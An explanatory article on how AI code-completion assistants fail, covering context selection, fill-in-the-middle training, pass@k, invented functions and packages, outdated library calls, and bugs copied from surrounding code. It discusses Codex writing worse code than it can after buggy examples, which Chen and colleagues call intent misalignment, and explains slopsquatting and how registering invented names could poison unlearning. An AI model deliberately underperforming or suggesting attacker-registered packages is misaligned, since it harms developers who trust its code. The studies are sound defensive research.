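# How AI Code-Completion Assistants Fail, and Why Developers Struggle to Convey Intent

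## How a completion assistant produces code and where errors enter

An AI coding assistant uses a language model trained on large amounts of existing code to write or change code for a developer. Its most familiar form is code completion, in which the assistant proposes what might come next as the developer types. Completion is older than these models. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025), which describes the completion model JetBrains built for its own editors, notes that most built-in engines used to suggest a single word or symbol at a time. Suggestions of whole lines and blocks have only recently become mainstream. Much of the research starts from Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on public Python code and introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). Descendants of Codex later powered GitHub Copilot.

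Assistants sometimes produce code that fails to run, or that runs but does the wrong thing. The code can also do exactly what the developer wrote down and still miss the developer's intent, which includes everything about the program's purpose that the developer didn't write down.

### Inline completion, chat assistants and coding agents

An inline completion appears at the cursor while the developer types, without any request. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, Copilot shows it as dimmed "ghost text" and bases it on the current file and other open files. The suggestion changes the program only if the developer presses Tab, and it normally only adds text. *From Completion to Editing* (2026) prints a standard prompt for this task, which tells the model to generate the missing code and not to change existing code. Newer "next edit" suggestions can change existing code too. If the developer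 adds a parameter to a function, Copilot can propose matching changes elsewhere in the file, which the developer also accepts with Tab.

A chat assistant receives a question or request, usually with the open file or some selected code, and replies with explanations and code that the developer can copy in. A coding agent receives a task and may carry it out directly. In GitHub's agent mode, for example, Copilot chooses which files to edit, proposes or runs terminal commands, and keeps revising until the task is complete. A separate plan mode has read-only tools and doesn't change the code until the developer approves a plan. Chat assistants and agents overlap in practice, since the chat panel described in VS Code's *Work with chat messages and responses* also runs agents that use tools and make changes.

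### From the cursor to the suggestion

Suppose a developer at an online shop is writing a function that averages customers' ratings. The developer has written the function's name and a one-line description, and the cursor is in the empty body, with other functions below it.

The editor first has to determine whether to request a suggestion. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier trained to make this decision using signals such as typing speed. Timing matters because the model takes a moment to respond, and by then the developer may have typed something that the suggestion no longer fits. In JetBrains' editors, only 31% of requests to the model led to a displayed suggestion, and developers accepted 31% of those, so roughly one request in ten ended in accepted code.

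Next the editor collects the context, which is everything the model receives before it writes. Its core is the text before the cursor (the prefix) and after it (the suffix). That is seldom enough, because the model has little built-in information about a private project. *Challenge on Optimization of Context Collection for Code Completion* (Ustalov, Bezzubov and colleagues, 2025) reports that most editors add material from the files the developer has open.

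Mellum's developers describe a more elaborate method. The editor gathers recently used files and files nearby in the project's folders, cuts them into overlapping chunks, and compares each chunk with the lines around the cursor. A chunk's score is the number of distinct text fragments it shares with those lines, divided by the number of distinct fragments in the two combined. If they share 20 out of 80, the chunk scores 0.25. The model receives the highest-scoring chunks.

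This is quick to compute, but shared wording is only a rough guide to relevance. Say the shop stores a 0 whenever a customer skips the rating, and the only record of this is a comment in the file that saves orders. If that file has few words in common with the averaging function, the comment never reaches the model.

A contest run by Ustalov and colleagues gives some idea of how much the choice of context matters. Contestants chose the context, and three fixed models then filled gaps in code from real projects. The organisers scored each result from 0 to 1 by how closely its character sequences matched the original code. On the public leaderboard for the Kotlin language, a stand-in for the open-files method scored 0.635, a randomly chosen file 0.627, and the best entry 0.713. Contestants could see the target code in that phase, so the best score may be inflated. The near tie between the other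 two is harder to discount, although the stand-in used files changed in the same commit (a saved set of changes) because nobody could know which files the original developers had open.

The model receives all this as a sequence of tokens, pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a run of spaces. Mellum's vocabulary has 49,152 of them. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary as the next one. The software picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and repeats. This is next-token prediction, and the probability of a whole suggestion x₁, x₂, …, x_T is the product of the separate steps:

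P(x₁, …, x_T | context) = P(x₁ | context) × P(x₂ | context, x₁) × … × P(x_T | context, x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

No step in the procedure checks whether a function exists or a formula is right. Chen and colleagues observe that a model trained this way generates code as similar as possible to its training data, even when it is capable of being more helpful. They count this as a failure of alignment with the developer's intentions.

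Prediction from left to right has an obvious drawback in an editor, where there is usually code below the cursor as well. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, got round it by rearranging the training text. They cut documents at random into prefix, middle and suffix, moved the middle to the end, and put a marker in front of each piece:

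prefix, middle, suffix → prefix, suffix, middle

The model still predicts one token after another, but by the time it reaches the middle it has already processed both sides of the gap. The editor software supplies the prefix and suffix, and the model generates tokens until it produces an end marker. Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes with and without the rearranged text and found no loss in ordinary left-to-right prediction.

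When filling a gap, a model often gives the end marker too low a probability because many continuations of different lengths are plausible. It can then run past the point where it should have joined the suffix, write its own ending, or copy the suffix repeatedly. Models trained only on whole tokens also do badly when the cursor is in the middle of a token, as after "from sym" in a line that should read "from sympy". The resulting error can be as small as wrong indentation and still break the code. Longer gaps are also harder to fill. The best 6.9-billion-parameter model in that study filled 75% of single-line gaps correctly and 44% of multi-line gaps.

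Completion models still had trouble stopping in the right place in 2025. Pavlichenko and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available model family, on gaps cut from real code. They measured the share of suggested lines that matched the original before the first mismatch. This score fell from 0.29 for the smallest model to 0.19 for the largest, and they suspect that the larger models wrote longer suggestions that ran past the end of the block. JetBrains built the benchmark and cut its gaps with the same tool that prepared training examples for its own model, Mellum. This should favour Mellum, but it doesn't explain the decline within the Qwen family. Mellum produced about 16 lines per gap before JetBrains retrained it on realistic gaps such as loop bodies, and 7 or 8 afterwards. It still tended to fill empty functions with placeholders that only raise a "not implemented"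 error, so the team added another round of training to discourage them.

A larger model might have done better on some of this, but there is little time to run one. JetBrains wanted 90% of requests answered within half a second, and chose a model of 4 billion parameters partly for that reason.

The raw output is then cleaned up. JetBrains cuts suggestions off at the end of the current block. Code printed in *From Output to Evaluation* (2025) removes text at either end of the generated piece that duplicates the code next to the gap. Removing duplicates can break a correct completion. If the code is `print(len(` before the gap and `)` after it, the correct completion is `items)`. A rule that deletes any overlap with the suffix would drop the bracket and leave a line that cannot run.

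Finally, a filter may hide suggestions that look unpromising. In de Moor and colleagues' live trials, developers accepted a larger share of the suggestions they saw (the acceptance rate) when the filter was on, but the share of code written by completion fell by 10 to 14%. The groups were small and the fall was not statistically significant, but a fall would be expected if the filter also hid some useful code.

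The developer can now press Tab to accept the suggestion, accept only the next word or line, press Escape to dismiss it, or keep typing. This is the last chance to catch an error, but De Moor and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers often accepted a snippet and put off checking it.

### Three standards that code can fail

Suppose the developer at the shop accepts this:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
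    """Return the mean of the ratings, or 0 for an empty list."""
    if not ratings:
        return 0
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

The function runs and meets its specification, the statement of what a program must do, which here is the line in quotation marks. But a zero in the shop's data means the customer gave no rating, and the developer wanted the average of the actual ratings. For the list [5, 4, 0], the function returns 3.0 instead of 4.5.

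Code that cannot run is comparatively easy to deal with because it usually produces an error message when the faulty line executes. Code that runs but doesn't meet the written specification is harder to notice. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the description asks for a function that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of w, x, y and z. Codex's function ran without errors, but it never changed w and returned only z times w. The researchers also found that each additional operation in a chain of instructions cut the share of correct programs by a factor of two to three. Current models can handle far longer requests.

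A careful reader who had only the code for `average_rating` and its description would find no fault, because the missing fact is in another file or in the developer's head.

### Testing by execution and pass@k

Researchers mostly judge generated code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Comparing the text with a reference solution works less well, because very different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a common measure of textual similarity. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

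Since a model can give a different answer each time, they reported results as pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. For each problem they sampled n programs, counted the c that passed, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that all k chosen programs fail, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds. The benchmark score is the average of this result over all problems.

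If n = 10 and c = 3, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30 for k = 1. For k = 5, there are 252 possible choices of five programs, 21 of which contain only failures, so pass@5 = 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that treating the five programs as independent draws, each with a 30% chance of passing, gives a biased estimate that is too low on average. In this example, it gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83.

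The 0.92 is useful only if someone can tell which of the five programs is correct. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem and the tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When the attempt with the highest average token probability was chosen instead, it solved 44.5%. An inline completion tool usually has no tests to choose by, so the 44.5% figure is more relevant to it.

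Passing the tests also doesn't prove that a program is correct. Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of, and most functions accept far more. `average_rating` would pass tests on [5, 4] and the empty list. A tester working from the description alone would have no reason to try a list containing a 0, and might well wrongly expect 3.0 for [5, 4, 0].

Tests can also reject valid programs when a description leaves some behaviour open and the test assumes one reading of it. Chen and colleagues met this problem when they collected extra training exercises. They generated 100 programs for each exercise and discarded the exercise as ambiguous or too hard if none passed.

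### Faults in the software around the model

Bad results can come from problems outside the model. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,864 user-reported bugs in three coding agents, based on the reports and the discussions beneath them: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenAI's Codex, which shares its name with the 2021 model. The largest group of causes, at 21.4%, was problems with connections to other services, such as rejected requests or expired login keys. Configuration and setup accounted for another 15.9%, and the model's own behaviour, including ignored instructions and wrong output, accounted for 10.0%.

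When the researchers sorted the same bugs by location, 37.6% fell in the layer that passes the model's instructions to tools, 25.0% in the layer that executes commands, and 6.4% in the model's reasoning and planning layer. They inferred these locations without reproducing the bugs.

The study is good evidence that the surrounding software fails often and in many ways, but weak evidence about how often the models fail. Zhang and colleagues point out that people report a crash that stops their work but tend to put up with a mediocre answer or quietly correct it. The researchers also did not regard occasional inaccuracy in a model's output as a bug in the tool. The 10% is therefore not the model's share of everything that goes wrong.

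Developers can find it hard to tell a fault in the model from a fault in the product around it. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code had become less capable, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning. The second was an instruction to keep answers short, which turned out to lower scores on one evaluation by 3%. The third was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. The bug had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

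## Packages and functions that do not exist or no longer work

A developer who asks for a linear regression may get `np.linear_regression(X, y)`. This looks like normal use of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, but NumPy has no such function, so the program stops with an error when it reaches that line. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of a code hallucination, which is generated code that refers to something that does not exist or contradicts the facts of the project or library.

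The name is a sensible guess, because NumPy's functions mostly have lower-case names, some with underscores, and a related library, scikit-learn, has a `LinearRegression`. Next-token prediction favours names that fit such patterns and doesn't check that the function exists, so an invented name looks the same on the screen as one that appeared thousands of times in the training data. Gao and colleagues add that many evaluations reward answering over abstaining, which encourages guessing.

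Invented package names tend to resemble real ones. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) studied packages for the programming language Rust, which are called crates. After they excluded the names of existing modules, 41% of the invented names they counted differed from a real crate's name by only one or two characters. In a third of cases, the nearest real name had hyphens and the invented one did not. Part of this resemblance may come from the researchers' own software. Five of the ten most common "crates" on their list are ordinary Rust names, such as RefCell and HashSet, with a stray "t" in front, which looks like a parsing error.

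Zheng and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, and found no significant effect on the rate of invented crates. If that holds generally, the wrong name is often the most likely one, and lowering the temperature won't remove it.

### Invented names and misused ones

Researchers define hallucination in different ways. Gao and colleagues divide it into three categories. Knowledge hallucinations are errors about a language or library. Functional misalignment is code that departs from the request, such as a bubble sort when the developer asked for a merge sort. Environment and dependency hallucinations occur when code relies on a package, version or file that the machine does not have.

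Zheng and colleagues summarise four other schemes for classifying hallucinations. Liu and colleagues (2024) sort them by what they conflict with: the request, the context or established knowledge. Ziyao Zhang and colleagues use similar categories for whole repositories, including one for conflicts with the project. CodeHalu, a benchmark by Tian and colleagues, sorts hallucinations by what happens when the code runs, and separates mapping, naming, resource and logic errors. CodeMirage, by Agarwal and colleagues, sorts them by type of defect.

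The broad schemes are useful for collecting failures, but under them almost any wrong program counts as a hallucination, even one in which every function exists. A reported "hallucination rate" therefore means little without the definition used.

Even the narrower category of library errors includes both functions that do not exist and real functions used incorrectly. Gao and colleagues list `np.linear_regression`, which is missing from NumPy, alongside `requests.get("url", data={"k": "v"})`, which passes data to a real function through the wrong argument. A mechanical check against the documentation can show that the NumPy function is missing, but identifying the `requests` error requires knowing what the function does and what the developer wanted from it.

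*Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by counting a hallucination only when the code contains a symbol (a class, method, constant or import) that is not in the library's documentation. The researchers gave two open models 51 pieces of Android code that used outdated calls, told them which new call should replace the old one, and asked for the rewritten code.

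In one case, the new call needed an object describing the audio, which the program has to assemble with a helper called a builder. The model used the right call but invented a constant, `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`. It also called `setStreamType` on the builder, although that method belongs to an older class. Tileria and colleagues count both errors as hallucinations, the second because the builder has no method of that name. They would have counted a real constant with the wrong meaning as misuse.

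Qwen2.5 got 32 of the 51 migrations wrong, and 26 of those failures contained at least one invented symbol. Codestral got 36 wrong, 21 of them with at least one invented symbol. The sample is small, but because the prompt had already named the correct new call, the results show that a model can be given the right function and still invent the symbols needed to use it.

Comparing the generated code with a correct answer did not expose these errors. One migration with an invented symbol scored 0.958 out of 1 on CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU that also considers code structure. A single wrong constant hardly changes the score, though it is enough to stop the program from compiling.

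### Calls that used to work

Some calls fail because the library has changed since programmers wrote the code that the model learned from. Maintainers rename parameters and move or remove functions. Before removing a function, they often mark it as deprecated, which means it still works but programmers should stop using it.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with seaborn, a plotting library. The request was for a plot with a certain amount of smoothing, using version 0.13.0. GPT-4o-mini's code would have been right for an earlier version, but it set the smoothing with `bw`, a parameter that version 0.13.0 had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

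Training data mixes code written for many versions of a library, and most of it isn't labeled by version. The context may not include the project's version either. Python projects often record it in a separate file such as `requirements.txt`, and an editor that picks context by recent use or shared wording is unlikely to include that file. The model then cannot determine which of several real forms of a function the project needs. If the library changed after the model was trained, the right form was not in the training data.

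Misra and colleagues tested whether models could pick the right form from several that they had probably seen. They wrote 328 Python problems around documented changes in 26 libraries, using versions released between 2014 and 2023. Each request named the version, and hidden tests ran the answer with that version installed. The largest commercial models in the comparison, including o1, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly solved 48 to 51% of the problems. GPT-4.1-nano solved 34%. Some of these failures are presumably ordinary programming mistakes, but their share is unknown because the benchmark has no matching problems without a version change. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier.

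Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help, and o1's score fell from 51% to 41%. Showing them error messages helped more. When a first attempt failed, the researchers gave the model the error from a visible test and let it try again, which raised scores on the hidden tests to between 52% and 70%. Visible scores rose more than hidden ones, so some repairs passed the visible test without fixing the whole problem.

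Misra and colleagues also tested a setting close to inline completion, in which the assistant received a file with the library version in a comment and the beginning of a function, but no description of the problem. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 32% of the problems without the description and 49% with it. Cline, an assistant that works inside the editor, solved 38% and 55% respectively using GPT-4.1. Giving the correct library version evidently doesn't make up for leaving out what the function is for.

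Real projects often depend on specific versions of many packages at once. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether generated code runs with a stated set of packages and versions, using 601 such sets built from 36 libraries. DeepSeek-V3 solved 88% of the problems in an extended edition of HumanEval, but only 24% of the problems in this test. It scored 66% when it was given code that worked with one set of versions and had to adapt it to another.

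Tests can miss an outdated call because a deprecated function still runs. Wu and colleagues tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 82 tasks where this could happen. It solved 30% of them when deprecated calls were accepted and 22% when they were not. The seven programs that account for the difference pass today but may break when the developer upgrades a library.

### Updated documentation in the prompt

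If a library has changed since the model was trained, the natural fix is to put the new documentation in the prompt. That documentation then conflicts with what the model learned in training.

In *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), Ashik, Wang and colleagues tested whether models follow their training data or the prompt when the two conflict. They collected 270 changes that Python libraries made after December 2023: 45 deprecated or removed functions, 128 modified ones and 97 new ones. They tested 11 models whose training data ended before that date. Each prompt asked for a short example that used the changed function, and included a brief description of the change, either alone or with the function's full documentation.

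A separate model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether the code showed any attempt to adopt the change. Its judgments matched those of human judges in 91% of a sample of 1,000. The researchers then ran the code that passed. In another round, they told the models to reason before writing code and then check it against the documentation.

| What the prompt contained | Code that adopted the change | Share of that code that ran |
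|---|---|---|
| Description only | 75% | 43% |
| Description and documentation | 93% | 66% |
| The same, with instructions to reason and check | 95% | 74% |

The last column leaves out code that ignored the change, so the chance of getting usable code is the product of the two percentages. This is roughly 32% with the description alone, 62% with the documentation and 70% with the added instructions. These figures are still too high, because code that runs without an error may do the wrong thing.

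Models had the most trouble with modified functions. When the prompt included the documentation, only 58% of the code that adopted such a change ran, compared with 77% of the code that replaced a deprecated function. A small change to a familiar function seems to be harder for models to follow than a new name. In 42% of the 195 cases where models failed to adopt a change even after the extra instructions, the code used nothing from the update. For instance, GPT-4o mini had the documentation for NumPy's new `unique_values` but called the older `unique`. In another case, it called the right new SciPy function but passed it the name of an integration rule that SciPy does not have.

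The study needed models trained before the changes, so it used old ones. The strongest of the eleven was GPT-4o mini, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current models perform. In this study, documentation mattered more than model size or the extra instructions.

Ashik and colleagues always supplied the right page. In practice, a search has to find that page for the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When Misra and colleagues gave models the three documents that their search ranked highest, GPT-4.1's score on their problems rose from 49% to 59%, and Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest score of any model, at 59.4%. The search found only about half of the relevant documents, so it accounts for part of the shortfall.

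In Wu and colleagues' tests, retrieval barely helped a Llama model write code from scratch. The model solved 51 of 335 tasks with retrieved material and 49 without it. Retrieved examples could also mislead the model. One task required two statistics, skewness and kurtosis, but the model called the skewness function twice, probably because it was following a retrieved pattern.

### Packages that nobody has published

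Most programs rely on packages from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone can publish there, and one command installs a package and its dependencies. An assistant that writes an import line or an install command is therefore recommending software to install.

In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models to measure how often the packages they recommend do not exist. On average, the commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they referred to, and the open models invented 21.7%. The lowest rate for any single model was 3.59%, for GPT-4 Turbo. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the study.

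Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. About half of the prompts are questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest. The results depend on which answers are included in the total. The fourth column below, calculated from Churilov's figures, excludes refusals, meaning answers in which the model declined or returned no usable code.

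| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of all answers with an invented package | The same, without refusals | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.4% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.1% | 31.5% |

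GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of bad package names among its mentions but the lowest share of answers containing one, mainly because it gave no usable code, and so named no packages, for almost a third of the prompts. Without these refusals, it ranks third by answers. Churilov had set it to minimal reasoning to save money, which may have affected both its refusals and its errors. The share of mentions is the better guide to how far to trust a given name, and the share of answers is the better guide to how often a developer will encounter a bad one.

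These figures come from the fourth version of the paper, dated November 2026, which replaces all earlier ones. Churilov originally compared the names with package lists from 2025, so packages published later counted as invented. The earlier versions also treated the name in an import line as the package name, but in Python the two can differ. For example, a program that uses the image library OpenCV imports `cv2`, but the package to install is `opencv-python`.

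For the new version, Churilov queried the live registries by two methods on two days and checked whether each package had existed when the model named it. Every model's rate of invented packages fell by about a fifth. Churilov removed 296 of the 1,394 names first counted as Claude Haiku 4.5's inventions, and 189 of those 296 were correct import names.

All five models now fall between the best result of 2024 and that year's commercial average. The 2024 figures lack these corrections, so the comparison may make the newer models look better than they are. The prompts have also been public since January 2025 and could be in the newer models' training data. DeepSeek V3.2 is the only open model to compare with the commercial ones, and Churilov warns that smaller open models may still do as badly as those of 2024. The study doesn't cover models released after April 2026.

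All five models had 104 invented package names in common, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. More than half of these differ by one character from the name of a registered package. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials and forum posts, which often call a package by an informal name, and that they apply naming conventions too broadly. Ember, a JavaScript framework, has modules with names like `@ember/service` that ship only inside its main package, and the models treat these modules as separate packages.

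The reported rate for Rust is much higher. Zheng and colleagues gave 2,794 tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, and classed 22% of the crate references as invented. About 45% of these were the names of real modules, mostly from the standard library, that the code used as if they were crates. By the distinction drawn earlier, these are cases of misuse, and excluding them would lower the rate to about 12%.

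Even that may be too high. The researchers' rules pick up a name before a double colon, but correct code can also contain `thread::spawn` if an earlier line imports `std::thread`. If their software did not track such imports, it counted some valid code as wrong. The Rust and Python percentages are therefore not comparable.

### When someone registers the name

When a model invents a package name, the developer usually loses only a minute, because the registry has no such package and the installation fails. But an attacker who notices that models suggest the name can publish a malicious package under it. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. When a developer runs the suggested command, the registry delivers the attacker's package, and its code runs on the developer's machine. This attack, called slopsquatting, resembles the older trick of registering misspellings of popular packages,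 but it relies on the model's errors instead of the developer's typos.

Naming a crate in Rust source code does not download it. The developer also has to list it in the project's `Cargo.toml` file, which adds a step between the suggestion and the harm.

Churilov checked 2,282 invented package names about six months after the models had produced them and found that someone had registered 25 (1.1%). Two of these packages were empty, npm had removed one for malware, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders also register such names, so a registration does not prove an attack.

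Churilov reported the shared names privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company, but the next day accidentally put the list in a public repository, where it stayed for six months. During that time someone registered 1 of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 others (1.1%). The comparison is too small to rule out a moderate effect from publication, since by Churilov's calculation it could have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10%.

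At least 23 packages that the models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries later removed. npm now holds 13 of those names itself, with a harmless placeholder in each. The attackers may have been trying to exploit typing errors rather than AI suggestions, since a name that resembles a popular package can serve both purposes.

Churilov counted suggestions and registrations but not installations, which determine the harm. This evidence suggests that few invented names currently lead to an attack. But the low rate of registration offers little protection, because registration is free and one malicious package under a shared name could reach users of all five models.

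### Checks before and after the model writes

An editor or agent can look up each package in the registry before it suggests or installs anything. This takes little work and catches every unregistered name, but it doesn't catch names that an attacker has already registered.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, added a second check for package names that do exist. A classifier marks packages as suspicious, mainly based on how many maintainers they have and whether they link to a GitHub repository. In tests with two open Llama models, the system flagged 179 suggestions. About half of the flagged names were on PyPI, including `pil`, `skimage` and `faiss`. A developer who installs one of these probably wants Pillow, scikit-image or faiss-cpu, and the installation can succeed without providing the intended package.

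The study is weak evidence for how often this happens. A flag doesn't prove that a package is malicious or even wrong, and about a third of the 300 prompts were designed to provoke bad names. The main model always produced an answer that passed the checks within two attempts on everyday data-engineering prompts, but failed to do so 73% of the time on the bait prompts.

Import names also complicate the lookup because they can differ from package names. The package `opencv-python` is imported as `cv2`, so a checker that searches the registry for `cv2` may reject a correct program. Raj and Sahu use a table of 24 known pairs, but their system consults it only if the registry has no package with the import name. If the system consulted the table first, an attacker could register a package called `cv2`, and the checker would accept it because the table maps that name to `opencv-python`.

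Functions can be checked against a library's documentation, much as packages can be checked against a registry. Tileria and colleagues built an index of every class, method and constant in the official Android specification, and wrote a program that looks up each symbol in the generated code. The program works out what type of object each method is called on, so it can catch a real method called on the wrong type of object. On their data, it raised no false alarms and found 73% of the hallucinations in Qwen2.5's code and 90% of those in Codestral's.

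Given the same task, GPT-5 mini found 67% and 56%, and between a third and a half of its alarms were false. An alarm counted as correct only if its explanation was also right. By design, the lookup passes any misuse of a real symbol. It is also tied to a single version of Android, so a project on an older version would need its own index.

Prompting reduces invented packages less than either kind of lookup does. Zheng and colleagues gave three open models the five most relevant real crates for each task and a warning about commonly confused modules. The rate of invented crates fell by one or two percentage points for two models and rose slightly for the third. Telling the models to check their own crate names, with up to three retries, cut the rate by two to three points, but such a check relies on the same knowledge that produced the error.

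Retraining addresses the cause more directly. Spracklen and three co-authors have proposed a method called adaptive unlearning, which trains a model away from invented packages and uses the registry to decide which names are real. They acknowledge, as Churilov points out, that if an attacker registers an invented name before the training, the method will count it as real and train the model to favour the malicious package. Going by the registrations that Churilov found, about one invented name in a hundred would be open to this problem after six months. Retraining also can't account for later changes to libraries.

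An assistant can choose the right package but an insecure version of it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow and asked for version numbers along with the code. When the models named versions, 37 to 56% of their answers included a version with a publicly listed security flaw. In most cases, the flaw was public before the model's training data ended. One model chose version 41.0.3 of `cryptography`, which has seven publicly listed flaws but installs without any warning.

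When the models wrote version numbers next to the import lines, only 20 to 63% of the results passed a check that the packages would install and support the calls in the code. The models tended to choose releases that came out 9 to 31 months before their training data ended.

Supplying external version constraints substantially reduced both the security flaws and the incompatibilities, while telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference. Many projects already have such constraints in a lock file, which records the exact version of every package in use. An editor could add the relevant lines to the context before the model writes code.

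## Errors copied from the developer's own code and instructions

Extra context helps an assistant only if it is correct, and much of that context is the developer's own unfinished work, including its mistakes. In 2021 Chen and colleagues tested how such mistakes affect Codex. They wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each of 30 HumanEval problems, then had Codex models of several sizes write functions for 158 problems. They placed three correct solutions to other problems, three buggy ones, or none above each problem description.

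One of the buggy solutions is a function that takes the names of two planets and should return the planets between them. It returns the part of the planet list that starts just after the first name and ends just before the second. This works for Mercury and Uranus, but for Earth and Mercury that part would have to end before it starts, so the function returns nothing instead of Venus.

Codex solved fewer problems after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. In some prompts the researchers added a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs. That helped a little but did not close the gap. The bugs were all in finished functions above the one Codex had to write, so it could still have written a correct one.

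### Whether Codex could have done better

Chen and colleagues count this result as a case of what they call intent misalignment. Suppose a model outputs B when the user would prefer A. The model is misaligned if it meets two conditions:

- It is capable of outputting A.
- It is capable of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

A model that cannot produce A is incompetent rather than misaligned, and a more capable model should do better. The researchers wanted to distinguish the two problems because misalignment could persist or get worse as models improve.

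Chen and colleagues call a model "capable" of a behaviour if someone could elicit it with a different prompt, a small amount of extra training, or another method that draws on abilities the model already has. A model also counts as capable if it succeeds at a task that depends on the behaviour. In the experiment, A is a correct function and B is a buggy one. Codex evidently could write more correct functions, because it did so after correct examples. There is less evidence that it could tell when the user wanted correct code. Chen and colleagues inferred this from their assumption that a little extra training would enable Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code.

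Another possible explanation is that the buggy prompts may have been so unlike anything in the training data that the model was not capable of writing good code after them. Chen and colleagues think this played little part, since GitHub is full of poor code and they chose common kinds of bug, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos. That is a fair reply for any one bug, but three faulty solutions in a row, each beneath a careful description that contradicts it, must be less common on GitHub than the bugs themselves. A control with equally odd but correct code would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

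The definition of "capable" is also very broad. Codex did worse with no examples than with correct ones, and the researchers also describe this as writing worse code than it is capable of. But correct examples can help by showing the format and the type of problem, as well as by setting a standard of quality. If doing worse on any prompt than on the best one counts as evidence of unused capability, nearly every language model meets the first condition nearly all the time. The conclusion then depends entirely on the second condition, which the researchers assumed. They concede in a footnote that their definition has "various problems and subtleties".

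Whatever the behavior is called, the same model on the same task wrote worse code when the surrounding code was worse, and a plain instruction did not prevent this.

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, explain the result as unwanted imitation. In the training data, buggy functions are probably followed by more buggy code than clean functions are, so a model predicts the data better if it expects bugs to follow bugs. Larger models are better at picking up patterns, including this one.

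They also point out that the larger Codex models still wrote more correct code, even after buggy examples. Suppose a small model solves 10% of problems after correct examples and 8% after buggy ones, while a large model solves 40% and 30%. The gap between correct and buggy examples is 2 points for the small model and 10 for the large one, but a developer with buggy code is still much better off with the large model. The small model could not lose more than 10 points, so the gap will probably widen somewhat whenever models improve from a low starting point.

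Chen and colleagues expected the problem to persist, and perhaps worsen, with more data and larger models. Results on other tasks are a reason to be cautious about such forecasts. McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and classed one winning task as a case of unwanted imitation. The task tests a form of argument that people often get wrong: if John has a pet, it is a dog; John has no dog; therefore John has no pet. In most model families, accuracy fell from nearly 100% for small models to nearly 0% for large ones, but GPT-4 then got almost everything right. The correct answer was always "yes", which exaggerates the swings, but the reversal shows that a trend within one model family may be a poor guide to how later models will perform.

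### A wrong line inside the function

A mistake in the function the developer is still writing is harder to get around. When an assistant has to continue unfinished code that contains an error, that code is called a buggy prefix. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, but they used open models that are now old, so their figures are best treated as historical.

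Their definition of a potential bug starts with a description h and an unfinished program s, which some continuation c turns into a program that satisfies h. If a small edit changes s to s′, and s′ followed by c no longer satisfies h, the edit has introduced a potential bug. The bug is only potential because a different continuation may still make the program work.

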